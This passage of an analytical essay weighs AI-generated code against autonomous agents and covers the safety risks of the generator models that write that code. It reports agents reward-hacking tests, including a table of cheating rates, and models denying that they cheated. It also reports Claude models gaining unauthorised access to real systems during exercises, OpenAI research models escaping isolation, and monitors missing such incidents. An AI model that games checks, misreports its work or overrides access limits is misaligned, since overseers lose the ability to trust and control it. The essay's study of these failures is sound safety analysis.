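Gwern applies this to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Suppose a decision takes 10 seconds, 5 for the software and 5 for the overseer. Software that runs 10 times faster cuts the total to 5.5 seconds, so the firm decides only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant software would leave the overseer's 5 seconds, so the firm can at most double its speed.

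A rival without an overseer has no such limit, and the faster the software gets, the more a firm would speed up by dropping its overseer. With today's software, doing so would double the firm's speed, cutting its time from 10 seconds to 5. With software 10 times faster, it would make the firm 11 times as fast (5.5 seconds to 0.5), and with software 100 times faster, 101 times as fast.

The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. The same could happen with a clerk who checks 1,000 decisions, 10 of which are wrong. If the clerk corrects 5 of those but wrongly overrules 1% of the good decisions, about 15 decisions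 end up wrong instead of 10.

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure toward them to persist because drivers want to reach their destinations, and good directions are only a substitute for that.

### Generated code removes one delay and keeps another

An artifact runs without anyone approving each action. In the function-calling test by Trooskens and colleagues, the generated code typically took 4.5 milliseconds per request, while the language model took 2,004. The model is the slow part here, so by Amdahl's law, removing it gives the largest speedup. They also estimate that a million requests a month would cost a total of $555 with generated code and $22,000 with the model.

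Much of the speed advantage disappears when the code calls a model. The invoice workflow with bounded calls took a median of 2.7 seconds per document, compared with 6.3 seconds for the model alone. The workflow's average was 10.3 seconds, because about one document in ten needed repeated attempts, and the slowest took 183 seconds.

People also still have to review the code at design time. The invoice workflow took 57 seconds to generate, so if its review takes two eight-hour days, the review accounts for 99.9% of the time between requesting the program and using it. A faster generator would then barely speed up changes, and a company in a hurry would save the most time by skipping the review.

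How much the review delay matters depends on how often the rules change. An insurer that revises its coverage rule once a year loses two days a year to review. But if fraudsters change tactics every three days and a bank needs two days to review each response, the bank's program is up to date only one day in three. An agent that adapted within minutes would be up to date nearly all the time. The bank could deploy each new program without review, but then nobody would notice if the programs drifted away from its policy, as the insurer's did when software chose each new version.

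Fast code also leaves people less time to step in. Gwern cites the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital to show how hard it is to find a fault in an automated trading system before losses mount. Readable code makes such a fault easier to find before the program runs, but it doesn't slow the losses afterward.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that even a system built only to make predictions gets better if it can act. An image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and 1 of a cat needs more pictures of cats, and it can get them if it can choose its own training data. A system can also choose how long to work on a hard case, which network designs to try and which experiments to run. AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

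Choosing the tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find an alloy's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It would need roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures to find the answer to within a degree or so, but only 10 if it picked each temperature to halve the remaining range. In simple problems like this, for an acceptable error ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random and to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them.

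Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is just a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

The proof also doesn't account for the delay and inconsistency that deciding can introduce. An agent could match a generated program by storing a copy and running it on every request. But if it consults a model each time to decide whether to run the copy, it takes seconds instead of milliseconds and may not always decide the same way. The proof also covers only the best an agent could do, and a company has to consider what else the agent might do.

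The argument about learning holds partly for artifacts. A finished program can't work out a new method mid-task. If a clinic starts describing failed treatments in unfamiliar words, a program that searches for fixed phrases will miss them until someone changes it. But a program can adapt in ways that its writer foresaw. The procedure for finding the melting point chooses each test based on the last result, yet it fits in a few lines of code that never change. An artifact falls behind an agent when nobody foresaw how it would need to adapt.

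A generator can also choose its data before the program goes into use. Poesia and Sampaio's method for writing chess features did this by focusing on the largest sources of error. The finished predictor benefits from those choices but doesn't choose data itself.

### When the best program is an agent

Stuart Armstrong makes a separate argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so, by having the owner copy the software into an agent or consult the tool so often that its advice amounts to action.

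In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would disobey if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. Another reader thought that sufficiently simple and finite programs would reliably remain tools, as compilers and digital watches do.

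The argument applies especially well to a generator, because its answer is software. Suppose a company asks for the program that extracts the most fields correctly from its invoices. In the invoice test, plain code did far worse than code that called a model, so a generator that optimizes only for accuracy should return a program that calls a model. If letting that model search the web and email suppliers raised accuracy further, the most accurate program would be an agent. A request that ranks programs by their results can therefore lead a generator to produce an agent even if the generator has no hidden goal.

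The company can prevent this by allowing only certain kinds of program, such as if-then rules or code that uses only approved functions. Software can check that a program complies before anyone reads the code, and a program that can't open a network connection can't call an outside model. The company then gives up whatever performance the forbidden programs would have added. That was about 60 percentage points on the invoices, but at most 4 on the function-calling tasks, where plain code already completed 96%.

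Companies may relax such a restriction over time. Another reader of Armstrong's post asked how to stop people making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A company might first let the invoice program call a model for bad scans, then let it email suppliers about missing totals, then let it keep a record of which suppliers reply. Each change would improve the results, and none would look like a decision to deploy an agent.

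### Drexler's and Barak's replies

Drexler argued that a general agent would offer buyers little extra value. People value AI for services such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and no single service needs every ability. If development services can supply whatever new service someone needs, a general agent mainly adds risk. An insurer wants correct coverage decisions and has no reason to care whether an agent or 25 lines of code makes them. Drexler nevertheless thought people would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many dream of doing so.

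This reply works best for services that people use repeatedly. An agent can start a new task from a few sentences of instructions, but an artifact needs a specification, tests and a review, and that effort is mostly wasted on a job that comes up once.

Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because he doubts that competition will force them to hand over the most important decisions. He thinks people will let AI systems act for them in tactical work that rewards speed, such as missile defence and financial trading. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader short of time could choose quickly from a menu of these. A strategy developed slowly can also include fast responses. Planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, for example, but it provides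 for a swift counterstrike.

Artifacts would let people keep some control over tactics too. Managers at a trading firm could spend a week reviewing a readable rule that then acts in milliseconds, but they might still lose to a rival whose system adapts during the day. People can also keep their authority without exercising much control, as a chief executive does by always picking the first option on the menu. Gwern compares people who oversee AI with drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the skill to correct them.

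The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reply. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares a model trained to predict text to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. The model can similarly supply intelligence to any person or agent that uses it. Answering Gwern, Barak accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, but argued that tools and agents would specialise. Training on fixed data turns computing power into intelligence very efficiently, so large predictors would do most of the intellectual work, and a light adapter could turn one into a chatbot or an agent. For the models of 2023, he put the predictor's share of the computing power at 99.9%. That share is now lower because developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions.

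In Barak's terms, the generator is a forklift that writes programs, and it need not be an agent. But if turning a predictor into an agent takes only a light adapter, competitors can do it more easily. Barak thinks specialisation makes many competing agents more likely than a single dominant one, but he doesn't claim this makes the outcome safe, and it may not be safer.

### What companies and programmers have chosen

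Most of the agents that businesses ran in 2025 had little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or on trial. Of 60 such agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Trooskens and colleagues mistakenly cite the 68% as a share of all 306 practitioners.

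Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out their agent's steps in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model determines only how each step is carried out. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it did so in an isolated test environment. These designs are close to artifacts with bounded model calls, although the model often does more within each step.

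Teams accepted these limits mainly because they found agents unreliable. Speed mattered less than it does in Gwern's trading example. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said agents this slow were still ten times faster than people.

Among the practitioners who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. This probably overstates the advantage of agents, because the figure comes from people who had deployed one and would exclude anyone who tried an agent and went back to plain code.

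Programmers have since given agents more freedom to act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can call. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Download counts don't show how often agents called each tool, and software development accounted for 90% of the downloads.

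Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar trend among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching. For other agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's economic argument. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

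The evidence is more mixed outside programming and in decisions about releasing software. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed agents to make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but these companies were deciding whether to remove the same kind of review that slows down artifacts, and many were unwilling. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that companies including Adobe and Salesforce got better returns from fewer, more targeted agents.

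How much autonomy people give AI depends on personal preference as well as the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy programmers gave agents varied much more between programmers than between activities such as planning and testing. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, many were happy for AI to do much of a task if a person kept oversight or the final decision. Respondents who expected to save money were more willing to automate, so price competition could weaken the preference for keeping a person involved.

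Agents are also increasing the supply of ordinary software. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI, which gives them a reason to prefer programs that run without a model. Agents use some of this new code as tools. Stein found that the share of new tool packages written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. An artifact and an agent can therefore be parts of the same system, with the agent deciding when to run the artifact.

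### Where each has the advantage

Artifacts have the advantage over agents when the same decision recurs thousands of times, the rules rarely change and someone can supply correct answers for testing. Examples are payroll, tax calculations, simple coverage rules and bank statements in a fixed layout. A company that switched to an agent for these jobs would pay more per case and get slower, less consistent answers in return for flexibility it seldom needs. Trading systems that must respond within milliseconds also need ordinary code, but that code doesn't have to be readable for them to compete.

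Agents have the advantage when each job is different and the method has to be worked out along the way. Programming is the clearest case, and running the code and its tests also exposes many mistakes quickly. Fraud investigation and defence against hackers also favour agents, because opponents can change tactics faster than people can review new rules.

Customer service and processing invoices from hundreds of suppliers fall in between. The natural product for these tasks is a fixed workflow with model calls, and competition will affect how much each call is allowed to do. A company gains by letting each call do more as long as the extra cases resolved are worth more than the added errors cost.

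The companies that sell AI have their own reasons to favour agents. If Anyone Builds It points out that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because users want this and investors are excited about it. Charging by the token gives companies another reason, since a customer who sends every request to a model buys far more tokens than one who has it write a program once.

Legal limits on highly autonomous systems, like those Aguirre proposes, would shift more of these markets toward artifacts, as would a rule requiring insurers to publish the code that decides claims. Without such rules, an insurer pays to make its program readable, while much of the benefit goes to patients and regulators, who can then find its mistakes. Competition therefore favors fast, cheap artifacts but gives companies much less reason to keep them readable.

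## The capable model needed to write the artifacts

Even if an insurer published every line of its coverage program, the model that wrote the program would still be unreadable and might be dangerous. Tool AI, oracles and comprehensive AI services also depend on a capable system, though at different points.

An artifact can be short and harmless, but a capable model has to write it first. An oracle is itself the capable system, so its operators have to keep it confined for as long as they ask it questions. A general tool AI would also be very capable, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that developing one might require another AI that is dangerous. CAIS relies on automated development, and services that can build whatever a client needs can also build harmful things.

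How dangerous the generator must be depends on what the artifact has to do. The small model that wrote table calculations on a laptop adds very little danger as a generator. A program that could run a company, if such a program exists, would probably need a far more capable generator.

Skalse wanted people to be able to rely on the program without trusting its generator. But he conceded in the discussion of *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* that in practice the generator would have to be "reasonably aligned". People would at least have to be able to motivate it to write honest code.

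### Risks that remain if companies deploy only artifacts

Suppose a country let companies deploy artifacts but not frontier models. Four risks would remain at design time:

- Someone could steal the generator or misuse it. A model that can write a fraud filter can probably write malicious software too, and a thief would ignore the rule about deployment.
- The generator's owner could use it privately, for example to trade shares or to design a more powerful model.
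- The generator could do harm while its developers train and test it.
- The generator could put flaws in an artifact or leave them there by accident, and a skilled programmer can make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake.

Reading the artifact only helps reviewers find flaws in the artifact itself. A reviewer can confirm that 25 lines of code apply the coverage rule correctly, but won't learn from the code who else has access to the generator or what the generator did in a test last week.

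Private use can also closely resemble deployment. OpenAI lets its staff use new models before the public can. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of its procedures, describes models at this stage with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls the move to staff use a large change in risk. A ban on releasing frontier models would not necessarily cover this internal use.

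OpenAI's rules already treat some models as dangerous before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

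### Is writing software a short-sighted task?

Skalse thought a generator would be much easier to make safe than an independent agent. He argued that writing software is a "myopic" task, meaning that a system can do it without lasting aims. The generator could then be more tool-like than the program it writes.

Some generators fit this description. In Poesia and Sampaio's chess trials, ordinary code determined each request to the language model. The model had no task that continued from one request to the next, so a worse answer now would have gained it nothing later. Short requests don't always reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues got better results by asking for one rule at a time than by asking for a complete classifier.

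Singh and colleagues instead used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as generators. Each agent edited a single file containing a predictor, ran the accuracy and readability tests, checked whether the scores had improved, saved the results and started again. The instructions included "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". If the agent stopped anyway, software sent it the message "Continue." A run typically lasted 50 to 200 rounds.

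The agent also kept a log of every design it had tried and its score, so it could use early results in later rounds. For example, it might try an unpromising design in round 10 because the result could help it choose a better one in round 60. Its aim therefore lasts for the whole run, although a person can end the run at any time.

Skalse was right that a system can write some software without lasting aims, but developers don't always build generators that way. They have good reason to run a generator in a loop, because it can then learn from its own results. Even an aim that ends with the task can cause trouble during it, for instance by giving the generator a reason to cheat.

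### Generators that cheat on their tests

A coding agent can pass its tests without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

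The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
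| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters, because tests reject honest failures but may let cheats through. Suppose a generator cheats on 4% of its attempts at a difficult program, cheats always pass, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 cheats and 192 of the 960 honest attempts pass, so about 17% of the passing programs are cheats. If the program were easy and 96% of honest attempts passed, the share would be only about 4%.

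*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a larger effect in cybersecurity exercises. On average, 22 models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and such instructions increased cheating in four models. Asking models whether they cheated may not reveal it either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute would not admit to cheating when asked.

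These were hacking exercises, so the rates may be quite different for a generator writing invoice rules. But some of Singh and colleagues' agents also broke an instruction by writing test answers into their predictors.

A shared record of past work can spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated.

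Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When given an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The effect might be weaker for Singh and colleagues' agents, which read a log of their own attempts, not their teammates'. Developers could still delete rejected cheats from the log as a simple precaution.

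A cheating generator can produce an artifact that works only on the tests. Suppose the generator has access to 200 test invoices and their correct totals. A program that stored the 200 totals would score 100% and fail on the next invoice. Anyone reading the code would spot the list, but it would be harder to spot a rule that adds 20% tax because every supplier in the tests happens to charge that rate. Tests that the generator did not have access to can expose both problems, as long as they include suppliers with other tax rates.

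Learning to cheat may also affect how a generator behaves elsewhere. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Harm before release

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four occurred in security exercises that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

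Anthropic found two main problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete the exercise. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the exercise from various points.

The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the exercise. They were therefore short-sighted in Skalse's sense but still did harm by pursuing the immediate task recklessly. A generator without lasting aims could do harm in the same way.

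Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious. Anthropic later simulated the worst incident, and the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but they always correctly described the setting as simulated before acting, so it is unclear how they would behave on real systems.

Models that nobody plans to release can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes controls that the company tightened after its models escaped isolation during an internal security test in July and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

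In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

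OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Models at this stage haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions without a person looking at each one. Experiments can also be larger than ordinary use. In one, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem.

The Anthropic incidents and OpenAI's July incident all happened in hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. A generator writing invoice rules would not be instructed to attack anything. But developers of a very capable generator would probably test its hacking ability whether or not they planned to release it. Deploying only artifacts would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they all happened before release.

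### Running the generator briefly and offline

A generator only has to run while it writes a program. If a company wants 50 programs a year and each takes an hour, the generator runs for 50 hours a year, while an agent that is always on runs for 8,760. The company could copy the necessary data and documentation onto a sealed computer, run the generator, take out the finished program and shut the computer down.

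This works only if the computer really is sealed. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Isolation therefore has to withstand configuration mistakes, and people must keep it on even when a connection would be useful. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, so this reply is strong when the isolation works.

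Isolation and monitoring are also expensive. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had added great cost to its research and delayed it. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Even if each customer uses the generator only briefly, its owner may have to run it constantly. If 10,000 companies each needed 50 hours a year, the total would be 500,000 hours, or an average of 57 copies running at all times. The owner would also have to train the generator first, and OpenAI's September incident happened during training. Between runs, someone could still steal the model from the computer where it is stored.

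### Checking the output at leisure

People can spend a month checking a generated program, whereas someone who asks an oracle for urgent advice may have to act on the answer within minutes. The checkers can also switch off the generator so that it can't respond to their questions or try to persuade them. For the check to work, they need a program short enough to understand, a clear statement of what it should do, and tests that the generator couldn't influence.

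They also have to keep doing the checks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people check an AI's answers less as they come to trust it. A team that has approved 40 good programs from the same generator may only skim the next one, especially if a competitor releases its programs without review.

Reviewers could use other models to help, but those models might be misled. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the exercise as simulated. An AI reviewer should therefore judge what a program does without seeing the generator's explanation of it. Developers could also remove comments from the code before the review.

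### Using a narrower generator

Developers could avoid much of the danger if a weak model could write the program. The results for small predictors and table calculations suggest that weak models can already do this for some jobs. Templates like those of Trooskens and colleagues also help, because they leave the model less to write.

For harder programs, this reply works only if a model can be good at writing the program without also having dangerous abilities. A model that could write only rules for sorting invoices would be little help to a thief. But instructions wouldn't remove a coding model's other abilities, just as telling a general model to translate doesn't remove its others. Developers would have to limit the model's abilities, which is harder than limiting the tasks they give it. Nobody knows how much they could limit them before the programs became too poor to use.

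### A Scientist AI as generator

Scientist AI might provide a capable generator without aims of its own. Its Predictor gives probabilities, so other software would have to produce the programs. Bengio and colleagues don't describe such a generator, but their design suggests how one might work. The scaffold could propose several programs and query the Predictor about each one, for example for the probability that it pays only invoices that match an order and the probability that it causes a specified harm. The scaffold would discard programs that were too risky and keep the best of the rest. The search procedure would be ordinary code that people could read.

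The scaffold would need a source of good candidate programs, since random code almost never does anything useful. The Scientist AI design includes an Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements relevant to a question. These statements can include code, so developers might be able to adapt the Explainer to propose programs. They could also use an ordinary coding agent, but then the programs would again come from an untrusted generator, with the Predictor reviewing them.

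A long search would also tend to find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 bad programs. If the scaffold tries 200,000 bad programs before it reaches a good one, the Predictor will approve about 20 bad programs along with the good one. This could happen even if the Predictor were completely honest. The scaffold could then test the approved programs, but this would remove only the bad ones whose faults the tests covered.

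The safety bound doesn't establish that such a generator would be safe, because it doesn't cover honest mistakes or agents that people build around the Predictor. The Predictor would also need to be accurate enough about code to compete with models trained in the usual way.

Consequence-invariance could make that harder. Developers could train the Predictor on a fixed set of programs and the results of running them, but they couldn't reward it for recommending programs that then did well in use. A competitor could use that kind of feedback to improve its own generator.

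Even a Predictor with no aims would be worth stealing, since a thief could run it without the scaffold that withholds dangerous answers.
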